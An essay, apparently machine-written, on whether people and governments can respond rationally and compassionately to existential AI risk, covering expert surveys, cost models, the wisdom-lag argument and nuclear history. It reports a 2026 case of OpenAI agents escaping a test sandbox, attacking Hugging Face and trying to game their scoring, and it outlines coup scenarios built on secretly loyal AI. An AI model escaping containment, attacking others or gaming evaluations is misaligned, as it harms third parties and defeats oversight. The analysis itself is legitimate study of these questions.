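# Whether the public and policymakers can react rationally and with compassion to existential AI risk

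## What a rational and compassionate reaction would be

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many researchers, including some at the companies that build artificial intelligence, believe that AI poses such a risk, especially if it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. If they are even partly right, much depends on how the public and governments respond. Both may ignore the risk, panic, despair, turn on one another or press for sensible precautions. Researchers can study whether people and policymakers are able to react rationally and with compassion without first settling how dangerous AI is. But they need a standard for a good reaction, because observers may disagree about whether someone who stays calm is being sober or is in denial.

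### July to September 2026

Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, the people who predicted disaster seemed to be losing the argument, and attention had moved to AI's economic promise and dangers. That changed in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know this was happening. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, says they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that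 roughly 700 joined the attack, mostly to find out how the test scored them and to outwit it. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that later that month more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) dates Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, a leading AI company, to 8 September. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of racing to build systems they cannot fully control. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning AI with human values, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic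 researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate the models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. OpenAI also paused part of its model training in August and again in September. The poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans by then wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

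The breach should change a careful reader's estimate of the danger more than Coxon's resignation does, although it was Coxon's thread that went viral. The breach was new because hundreds of agents had coordinated, without being asked, to attack a real company. Coxon mostly told the public what surveys had recorded for years, that many AI researchers have such fears.

### Two catastrophes

People who worry about "AI ending everything" often have one of two quite different outcomes in mind. *Extinction* in the strict sense means that no living member of the species remains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out how demanding that is. People live all over the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to reach the survivors. The collapse of civilization does not entail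 extinction. (Nor does extinction need a collapse first.)

The other catastrophe is the loss of democracy, which could happen without anyone dying. It counts as an existential risk only if it is permanent. Many dictatorships have ended, so anyone who fears a permanent one has to explain why AI would keep it from ending.

Disempowerment is people's lasting loss of control over their own future, whether to AI systems or to a few people who command them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and economies serve people partly because people control them explicitly, as voters and consumers, but mainly because these institutions cannot run without people. A government needs its citizens' taxes, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. It needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order and who come from the population they would have to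 suppress. It also needs officials and judges, who use their own judgment when they apply the law.

Suppose that AI does most of this work. Tax revenue then comes from AI profits, so the state, like one that lives on oil revenue, can neglect its citizens and still fund itself. It can use automated surveillance and weapons without relying on people who might refuse orders. Elections may continue, but the government has few practical reasons left to heed them. No one needs to plan this, since companies and states that keep people in charge would lose ground to rivals that do not. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs. On this account, dependence on people limited past tyrannies, and AI could remove that limit.

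The weak point of the gradual scenarios is the assumption that AI progress continues undisturbed while everything around it changes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption as common to these scenarios and criticises two of them, including Kulveit and colleagues'. If mass unemployment or political revolt interrupted AI development, the process they describe might stall. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance and argue that economic power brings political and cultural power, which then weakens the resistance. This mechanism is plausible, but no society has yet gone through it.

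A faster route is a deliberate seizure of power. Forethought's research report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a handful of people, or even one person, could do this in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The heads of an AI project could give the systems secret loyalties that inspectors fail to detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking. In each case, the plotters would no longer need to recruit large numbers of human accomplices, the step at which many coups fail.

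Some people who dismiss the risk of extinction take this second catastrophe seriously. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says he thinks talk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown but calls centralized control of AI the biggest danger. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranked the centralization of power among the five most severe harms they expected by 2030. The distinction matters for policy because a remedy for one catastrophe can make the other more likely. Confining the most powerful systems to a few well-guarded projects might make a runaway AI less likely, but it would give those projects the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

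### What "rational" requires

A rational reaction here means having beliefs that fit the evidence, acting in proportion to the risk, and being ready to revise both beliefs and actions. A response is proportionate if its burden fits how bad the outcome would be, how likely it is, and how much the response would lower the risk. People can err in either direction. Some react to how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is, which psychologists call probability neglect. Others show optimism bias, expecting better outcomes than the evidence warrants, especially for themselves, so people can be calm without having thought clearly.

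Being afraid doesn't prove that someone has reasoned badly. Fear is in part a judgment that something you care about is under threat, and that judgment can be correct. A patient facing an operation that kills one person in twenty has good reason to be afraid, even though she will very probably live. Fear is irrational when the threat is imaginary, when the strength of the fear bears no relation to the odds, or when no good news can reduce it. Reasonable fear can still lead to a foolish act. If the patient would die without the operation and flees the hospital out of fear, fleeing is a mistake even though her fear is reasonable.

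Fear can be reasonable even when the odds are uncertain. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, and that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If an informed person cannot rule out a figure like that, concern is appropriate now, before anyone has a better estimate.

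Readiness to revise is harder to judge from outside, since people also change their minds for bad reasons. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard talk where Soares argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent. Of the fifteen who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Newcomers will therefore revise quickly, but these newcomers may not have revised well, because they had chosen to attend, had heard one advocate for an hour, and came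 out more confident as well as more worried. Ten experts are too few to prove much, but the pattern is what one would expect if the arguments were new to some listeners and familiar to others.

### How far the experts disagree

Someone who wants her beliefs to fit the evidence will ask the experts. The largest set of answers comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues responded, 15 percent of those contacted. Each respondent got one of three wordings of the extinction question. AI Impacts collected the next round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, puts that round at 1,580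 usable responses, with a response rate of 10 percent.

The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel ask AI experts precise forecasting questions at regular intervals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 they asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. Respondents answered once assuming slow AI progress and once assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans by 2030.

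| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | The same as in the first row, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
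| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | The same as in the first row | 10% | 18.3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% | – |
| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% | – |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. In the December 2024 round, 26 percent of respondents put the chance at one in four or more.

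Taken literally, the 2023 answers are inconsistent. Loss of control is one way for AI to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe of that kind cannot be likelier than an AI catastrophe of any kind, yet the narrower question drew the higher median. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Framing also affected the mean. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, the mean for "extremely bad" was 9 percent, compared with 16.2 percent on the direct question. The median was 5 percent both times. These results give some support to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which objects to how the questions frame the matter, and some to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which replies that every wording in 2023 produced a median of 5 or 10 percent. It is probably best to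 trust the medians as a rough indication of what researchers believe and to put little weight on the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

The wording also matters when people repeat the figures. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told TVW that the median view was roughly a 10 percent chance that the technology "kills us all". But the question the researchers answered also covered disempowerment, which people might survive.

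Individual estimates vary much more. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50 percent for extinction, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, reportedly, at 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates or slows the industry. The expert panel's median for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, even with rapid progress, is 1 percent. By contrast, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam reports that she and her colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them and found little concern about an existential threat. The two surveys may conflict less than they seem to, since a person can assign 5 percent to a catastrophe and still name something else when asked what worries her most. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade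 kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that among 50 Nordic experts, three mathematics professors gave 60 to 80 percent, others called the risk low, and others said nobody knows enough to give a number.

Each pool of experts has its own bias. People who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to go into safety research. Few conference authors come from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Being skilled at building AI also doesn't make someone especially good at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues warn.

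For a layperson, a range of probabilities seems more defensible than a single estimate. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 30 percent can both cite informed people who agree with them. Treating the risk as zero or as a certainty is much harder to justify.

### A worked example: what is one percent worth?

Proportion is easier to see with money. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, supplies the sums in Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth

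$10,000,000 × 0.01 = $100,000 per person,

which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger falls somewhere in the next two decades, one can spread the sum over twenty years. That makes $5,000 a person each year, or about 5 percent of GDP. For comparison, Jones reckons that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic to meet a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

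But $100,000 is the price of making the *whole* risk disappear, and no one knows how to do that. Write *p* for the probability of death and *e* for the fraction of it that the spending removes. The most a person should pay is then

$10,000,000 × *p* × *e*.

With *p* at 1 percent and a programme that removes a tenth of the risk, this falls to $10,000, or $500 a year. If the programme does nothing, the right amount is zero, however high *p* is. If *p* is 10 percent and *e* is one tenth, the amount returns to $100,000. Two people whose estimates of the danger differ tenfold can therefore agree on the budget, if the one who sees less danger thinks the programme would remove ten times as large a share of it. Much public argument addresses *p* but not *e*.

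Jones builds this into a fuller model. By his summary, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even if one places no value on future generations. Klement's investment newsletter, *Preventing the terminator scenario*, cites a case from the paper in which mitigation removes only 20 percent of the risk and the best share of GDP is 5.9 percent. These large figures depend on how effective mitigation is, which Jones has to assume. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) states bluntly that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. Jones declined to name an exact figure when speaking to Gilson (2026). His calculation is best read as a strong case for finding out what works and increasing the budget if something does. It also counts only deaths, so it would leave out a permanent loss of democracy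 that killed no one.

### Compassion, and for whom

Compassion is concern for others' suffering and a wish to relieve it, whereas empathy is sharing another person's feelings. A doctor can have compassion for a terrified patient without feeling terrified too, and will probably treat the patient better as a result.

The people at risk from AI include nearly everyone alive, and most of them had no say in whether anyone should build it. A compassionate reaction would require caring about billions of strangers, which is hard because people's concern barely rises with the number affected, a tendency called scope insensitivity. It would also require caring about people whom precautions would hurt. If AI would speed up the discovery of a cure, for example, some patients would die because of a delay.

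The interests of future people also count, though how much is disputed. According to Klement, giving weight to later generations raises the optimal level of spending in Jones's model to 29.5 percent of GDP. Shulman and Thornley, philosophers sympathetic to the interests of future people, argue that a democratic government cannot base policy on this reasoning because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They add that governments do not need it, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied to people alive today, already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do.

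Some people are frightened by the risk. Mocking them is unkind, and reassuring them with claims no one can back up is a kind of contempt. They can fairly ask for an honest account of the odds, including how little anyone knows.

Compassion for opponents is the hardest to keep up, because each side in this dispute believes the other is putting lives at risk. Coxon wrote that his former employers were gambling with everyone's lives, but also that people at Anthropic understand the stakes and feel trapped in a race, a more generous view than many of his supporters would accept. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, says he would quit if he did not believe his work directly lowers it, according to SMARTmania. People can think he is mistaken and still recognise his motive. The same goes for a sceptic who opposes a safety law because he fears it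 would entrench a few giant companies. People can be compassionate without giving way. A regulator can halt a company's project while accepting that most of its staff want their own children to live.

People disagree about whether human beings can manage all this. Some think they mostly cannot, because of a wisdom lag in which judgment, feeling and institutions improve more slowly than technological power grows. Others think people cope with frightening truths better than their leaders expect, and that leaders should therefore tell them plainly. Still others believe that the alarm is itself the irrational reaction, and that it draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

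## The view that human wisdom has fallen behind technology

The worry that people are not wise enough for their own inventions is much older than today's AI, but its modern form dates from the atomic bomb. In May 1946 Albert Einstein sent a telegram to several hundred prominent Americans, asking for $200,000 for a campaign to persuade the public to think differently about war. *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 25. maj 1946*, a chronology from the Danish peace archive Det danske Fredsakademi, reproduces the New York Times report, including Einstein's famous line that "The unleashed power of the atom has changed everything save our modes of thinking". Einstein added that those with the power to make great decisions had not yet noticed the crisis.

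In *The Real Problem Is in the Hearts of Men*, an interview about the appeal, Einstein compared humanity to a species that must adapt to a new habitat to survive. He thought adapting meant giving up military competition and setting up a world authority, and eventually a world state. He saw no hope in radar or underground factories, and thought that without cooperation the world faced "certain disaster". Holt (2015), in *Meeting Einstein's challenge*, describes the "old thinking" that Einstein opposed, which included the beliefs that wars are inevitable, that a country must match every enemy build-up, and that nuclear bombs are just stronger conventional ones.

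Günther Anders, a German-Jewish philosopher who had fled the Nazis, saw a problem more basic than foreign policy. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) sets out the argument of his main book, which was published in 1956 but did not appear in English until 2025. Anders argued that some human faculties, such as making, imagining, feeling and taking responsibility, stretch much further than others, and he called this mismatch the Promethean gap. Engineers can build a hydrogen bomb, but nobody can fully imagine or grieve what it does: "We can bomb hundreds of thousands into the ground but cannot sufficiently mourn them". In a 1957 essay quoted on the website Aphelis, Anders wrote that the people who control the weapons are as incompetent as everyone else, and that this is not their fault.

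He proposed fear as the remedy. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes his advice to "have the courage to be afraid" and to force oneself to feel as much fear as the size of the danger warrants. That advice encourages probability neglect, because it bases the level of fear only on how large the catastrophe would be, not on how likely it is.

The biologist E. O. Wilson gave a short version of this view at Harvard in 2009, when an interviewer asked him whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. According to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, he answered "Yes, if we are honest and smart", then said that the real problem is that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology".

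### The argument in four premises

Remarks like these are not yet an argument, but later writers have supplied most of one. It has four premises:

1. Humanity's technological power grows quickly.
2. Its wisdom grows slowly, if at all.
3. People could master earlier technologies by trial and error.
4. An existential mistake allows no second trial.

If all four are true, people will have to get some technology right at the first attempt, with roughly the wisdom they have now.

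Max Tegmark, a physicist who writes for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, argues in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016) that technological capability doubles again and again because each breakthrough helps people make the next one. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord likewise told the Los Angeles Review of Books that humanity's power has grown exponentially over several centuries while its wisdom has not kept up.

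The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that growing technological power endangers people more than it protects them, because harming is easier than helping. They point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. A life depends on countless conditions, so removing one can end it, while preserving it means maintaining nearly all of them. They also note that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year programme that had to reach every country, while someone could cause a global epidemic much faster by releasing a modified virus in the major airports. They expected that in this century many people, perhaps millions, would gain the power to destroy life on Earth, and they named AI among the means.

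John Harris, a bioethicist and Persson and Savulescu's most persistent critic, finds it absurd to claim that doing harm is easier than doing good. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) cites the passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009 and probably saved all 290 people aboard. He adds that vaccines save lives as fast as guns take them. Persson and Savulescu reply that a rescuer has to be lucky enough to be near a threat he can stop. For ordinary harms, neither side seems clearly right, since the answer depends on what one counts. For extinction, Persson and Savulescu seem to be right, because stopping one attempt to destroy the world still leaves it open to the next, and a single success would be permanent.

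Persson and Savulescu base the second premise on evolution, arguing that human morality took shape in small groups where everyone knew each other and could affect only their immediate surroundings and the near future. They write that in the roughly 2,500 years since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, moral education has improved people very little compared with how much their tools have improved. Andersson (2014), in *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed*, quotes the conclusion of their book *Unfit for the Future* that people are "not by nature equipped with a moral psychology" that lets them cope with the problems technology now creates. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, writes that wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". Einstein, Anders and Wilson also rely on this premise. It has the least measurement behind it of any of the premises, because nobody has charted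 wisdom over time the way engineers can chart explosive yield or computing power.

Tegmark gives the clearest account of the third and fourth premises. People invented fire and then fire alarms, cars and then seat belts and airbags. They could gain the wisdom to manage a technology after inventing it because early mistakes, however many people they killed, left others alive to learn from them. He argues that a first mistake with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology or powerful AI might leave no one to learn from it. Ord also says that existential risks require foresight instead of trial and error.

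AI belongs in this class less clearly than an all-out nuclear exchange does. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, for example, was a mistake that people could study and learn from. If small AI failures keep coming before large ones, the third premise still holds for AI to a large extent, and people may learn to manage much of the risk by trial and error. The pessimist has to add that the first really dangerous system could behave well until it is too late to correct it, or that companies will learn too slowly from the small failures. Both are possible, but neither follows from the fact that technology has advanced faster than wisdom.

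### Three claims inside one word

Writers who say that human wisdom has fallen behind technology use "wisdom" in at least three different senses. They may mean that individuals reason badly, that individuals feel too little, or that institutions reward the wrong conduct.

Holt attributes the gap between wisdom and technology to how people reason. He thinks nuclear weapons require people to think about whole systems, and that studies of adult development suggest only a small, mature minority can do this, though he admits the studies are all American. His own examples are also reasons not to despair, since he notes that ordinary voters chose Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, and that a society needs wise leaders more than it needs a wise majority.

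Anders blames this gap on feeling, and Persson and Savulescu mostly do too. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, a later paper on their argument, describes how people care more about the near future than the far one, and more about family and friends than about large numbers of strangers. Psychologists use the term "psychic numbing" for the way feeling fades as the number of people rises. Knowing what is right does not fix this, because people often fail to do what they know they should.

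Einstein's complaint was mainly about institutions, despite the title of his interview. Persson and Savulescu also criticize democracy, which most people regard as a safeguard. BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?* quotes their book as calling it "more likely that democracy will bring history to an end" through a failure. Dawsey, writing for a socialist magazine, makes the institutional argument against Anders. He objects that if the gap lies in human nature, the explanation leaves out capitalism, competition and profit, and it is hard to say who could resist. Anders would have answered that it is absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. That is true for the people threatened by the bomb, but it doesn't explain who decides to build it or why.

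The three claims call for different remedies. If people reason badly, they need education or better advice. If they feel too little, information will not be enough. If institutions are at fault, even clever and kind people may do terrible things together, so improving individuals may not be enough.

### A race between two sensible companies

Tegmark asks why people manage technology so badly if nearly everyone prefers survival to extinction. His answer, which he credits to Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, is that incentives have driven people into a bad Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. It is bad when everyone would prefer another outcome that no one can reach alone. Tegmark traces overfishing, deforestation and global warming to the same cause.

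As an example with made-up numbers, suppose two AI companies, A and B, can each be careful or race for a market worth 6. If both choose the same pace, they split the market, and if only one races, it gets all 6. Each company that races also adds a risk of catastrophe, which lowers both companies' results by 2. In the table, A's result comes first and B's second.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
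| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 6 − 2 = 4 by racing. If B races and A is careful, A loses the market and still bears the risk from B, which leaves it with −2. If both race, A gets half the market and bears both risks, so it ends up with 3 − 4 = −1. Racing therefore improves A's result by 1 whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both race, and both end up worse off than if neither had entered the business.

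Both companies know about the danger and have already subtracted it from what they expect to gain, so stupidity doesn't explain their decisions. Jacob Coxon's account of his former colleagues at Anthropic is consistent with this.

The example also shows that reasoning and feeling still matter. Suppose the companies have underestimated the danger, and each racer really costs both of them 4. Racing alone now brings 6 − 4 = 2, less than the 3 from being careful. Racing against a racer brings 3 − 8 = −5, less than the −4 from holding back. A selfish company with accurate beliefs would stop. Or keep the original numbers and suppose that A cares about B's losses as much as its own. When A switches to racing, it gains 1 and B loses 5, so a compassionate A would hold back. (The table leaves out everyone else on Earth, who would bear the risk and get no share of the 6.)

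An institution can get the same result without making anyone wiser or kinder. A fine of 2 for racing lowers A's payoffs from racing from 4 to 2 and from −1 to −3, so being careful becomes the better choice whatever B does. However, someone has to impose the fine, and politicians have their own incentives. If the companies deal with each other repeatedly and can check each other's behavior, each can also agree to hold back only if the other does. The need for such checks is one reason to want outside evaluators.

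Real companies would dispute the payoffs. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may believe the world is safer if it stays in front. Every company in the race can believe this about itself, and although one of them could be right, they can't all be.

### The record since 1945

The second premise is a claim about history, so one can roughly test it. Einstein thought humanity needed a world authority to survive. Countries never created one, but none has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that fifteen or more countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Holt notes that many leaders, eventually including Ronald Reagan, recognised that nobody could win a nuclear war.

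How much wisdom it took to avoid nuclear war depends on why it was avoided. Some scholars mainly credit deterrence, which requires little more than a wish to stay alive. Others, notably the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, think that a moral taboo against using the weapons also developed. If deterrence was the main reason, ordinary self-interest can be enough when the incentives are right. That is encouraging about people, but only moderately encouraging about AI, because a government that launches a nuclear missile can expect retaliation within the hour, while a company that releases an unsafe system may profit before any harm occurs.

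The Montreal Protocol is a better counterexample. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Protocol in 1987, before researchers had settled what caused it. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty, the world has stopped making nearly all the chemicals it controls, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

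The treaty worked partly because it changed countries' incentives. It restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay for the change. It also had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. A few companies made the chemicals, they could develop substitutes, and the damage came on gradually enough for satellites and ground stations to track it. The treaty shows that governments can act on a scientific warning before the worst happens, but not whether they can do so when everybody wants the dangerous product.

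In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell dispute the claim that evolution fixed human sympathy at the size of a tribe. They point to the abolition of slavery, the spread of women's rights and growing concern for animals, none of which we would expect if the claim were true. On their account, people tend to limit their concern to their own group when they face scarcity, disease or hostile neighbours, and can extend it much further when they feel secure, so moral progress can reverse if conditions worsen.

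Persson and Savulescu concede some of the facts, citing Steven Pinker's estimate that if twentieth-century wars had killed people at the rate typical of tribal societies, two billion would have died instead of 100 million. But they answer that weapons are now so powerful that a single outbreak of violence could be catastrophic. They also point to Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s as proof that hatred can flare up when resources run short. Buchanan and Powell could accept both examples. The two sides mostly agree about when people turn on outsiders but disagree about whether to change the people or the circumstances.

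Newer evidence is mixed. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update, Ord credits climate action with keeping emissions lower than they would otherwise have been, and marvels that scientists had several Covid-19 vaccines within a year. He had expected humanity to unite against a clear and present danger, but in the pandemic the unity lasted only a few months before people divided along the usual political and national lines. Britain and the United States then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. He also judges that the risk of nuclear war has gone up.

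The strong version of the second premise, that wisdom hardly grows, therefore looks wrong. A weaker version still holds, which is that wisdom grows unevenly and often after a scare. That kind of growth would be enough for most technologies, but not for one whose first serious failure is final, so the argument has to rest more on its fourth premise than its rhetoric suggests.

### What survivors can infer

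People who believe in the wisdom lag can reply that the record looks good partly because of luck. Ord gives the example of the Soviet submarine B-59. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships were using depth charges to try to force it to the surface. The submarine had no radio contact, so its crew did not know whether war had begun. The ventilation had failed, the temperature was above 45 °C and men were fainting. The captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, agreed. Their agreement would have been enough to fire it on any of the three other submarines in the group. But the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board B-59, and he refused. Ord calls this the purest luck. Arkhipov's presence was luck, but his refusal showed the kind of good judgment that pessimists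 think people lack.

Tegmark counts more than a dozen occasions on which the world came close to accidental nuclear war. If there were twelve and each had a 10 percent chance of ending in war, the chance of escaping all twelve would be 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. If each had a 50 percent chance, it would be about 1 in 4,000. The safeguards were therefore probably better than a coin toss, but the world could plausibly have avoided war without good ones.

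The same reasoning applies to the whole period. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the chance of a clean record for the 81 years since 1945 would be

0.99⁸¹ ≈ 44 percent.

A clean record is therefore about what one might expect even if the risk of war is serious. At the same rate, the chance of war over another hundred years would be about 63 percent. But if the risk were 5 percent a year, the chance of getting through the 81 years without war would be under 2 percent, so the record is decent evidence against a risk that high.

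Survival so far is even weaker evidence of safety when the catastrophe would kill everyone. Anyone looking back after 81 years would see an unbroken run of survival whether the yearly risk of extinction had been almost nothing or 5 percent, because extinction would leave no one to look back. Survivors therefore cannot infer from their survival alone that they were safe. Philosophers dispute how far to take this argument, since one's own existence may be some evidence that the risk is lower.

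The point applies only partly to nuclear war. Ord writes in his update that scientists know of no way an all-out war with the arsenals of the time could have caused human extinction. Many people would probably have survived such a war and known about it, so we can learn something from the fact that it hasn't happened. But the broader fact that no technology has ever wiped us out offers very little reassurance.

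### Moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu conclude from the wisdom lag that if evolution has left people with too little altruism and too weak a sense of justice, researchers should look for drugs, genetic changes or other biological means to strengthen both. They call this moral bioenhancement. They think women are on average more altruistic and less physically aggressive than men, so they suggest, among other things, making men more like women in these respects. In an earlier paper, which Harris quotes, they wrote that such treatments should be compulsory if they were ever safe and effective.

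Harris's best-known objection is that moral enhancement would threaten freedom. He takes from Milton's *Paradise Lost* the idea that God made people able to stand but "free to fall", and he argues that goodness is worth something only if a person could have chosen otherwise: "There is no virtue in doing what you must." Persson and Savulescu reply that a morally enhanced person would act for the same reasons as the most decent people do today, and that we consider decent people free even though they could never bring themselves to commit murder. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) defends an even more extreme thought experiment, the God Machine, a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks the atrocious ones. They think it would leave people with plenty of freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the freedom lost. *Moral Bio-enhancement,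 Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (Pugh, 2017) identifies a gap in Harris's position, which is that he still has to explain why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than the good of people behaving well. That is very hard to explain when the wrong is killing everyone.

Harris's less famous objections are more damaging. One is that many disasters, such as Chernobyl, come from incompetence and negligence, and kinder people can still be careless. Persson and Savulescu accept this and claim only that moral improvement is necessary, not sufficient. Harris also thinks that education, law and public disapproval have reduced racism without anyone altering human biology, which fits Buchanan and Powell's account of moral progress.

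With AI, the decisive problem is time. Persson and Savulescu admitted in 2011 that finding and applying the techniques might take "quite possibly too much time". Their later paper *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement* presents bioenhancement as one part of a wider approach, alongside cultural and social measures, and denies that it is a "magic bullet". The title of Andersson's essay hints at a political difficulty as well. People too selfish and short-sighted to deal with the danger would have to agree to the treatment, pay for it and apply it to themselves. And in the race between the two companies, enhancing one chief executive would mostly help the other win.

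Harris would rather improve people's ability to think, through education and cognitive enhancement, and he expects smarter people to find solutions to most dangers, including those nobody has foreseen. AI companies now offer something like this by renting intelligence to anyone. Persson and Savulescu worried that extra intelligence would also speed up the technologies that make mass killing easier. Spitz (2026), a futurist, fears that people who hand their decisions to algorithms may lose the skill of making them, though he gives no measurements. If he is right, AI could widen the gap between technology and wisdom by weakening people's judgment while adding to their power.

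## The view that people can handle frightening truths

People who want governments and AI companies to speak plainly about catastrophe rely on two kinds of research. In the older kind, sociologists asked people who had just been through a flood, fire or bombing what they and those around them did. By these accounts, people behaved better than most officials expected. This evidence is more direct than arguments from evolution and the history of war, which pessimists about human wisdom mostly use. The newer research looks at what ordinary citizens decide when they get good information and time to discuss it.

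### Panic is rare

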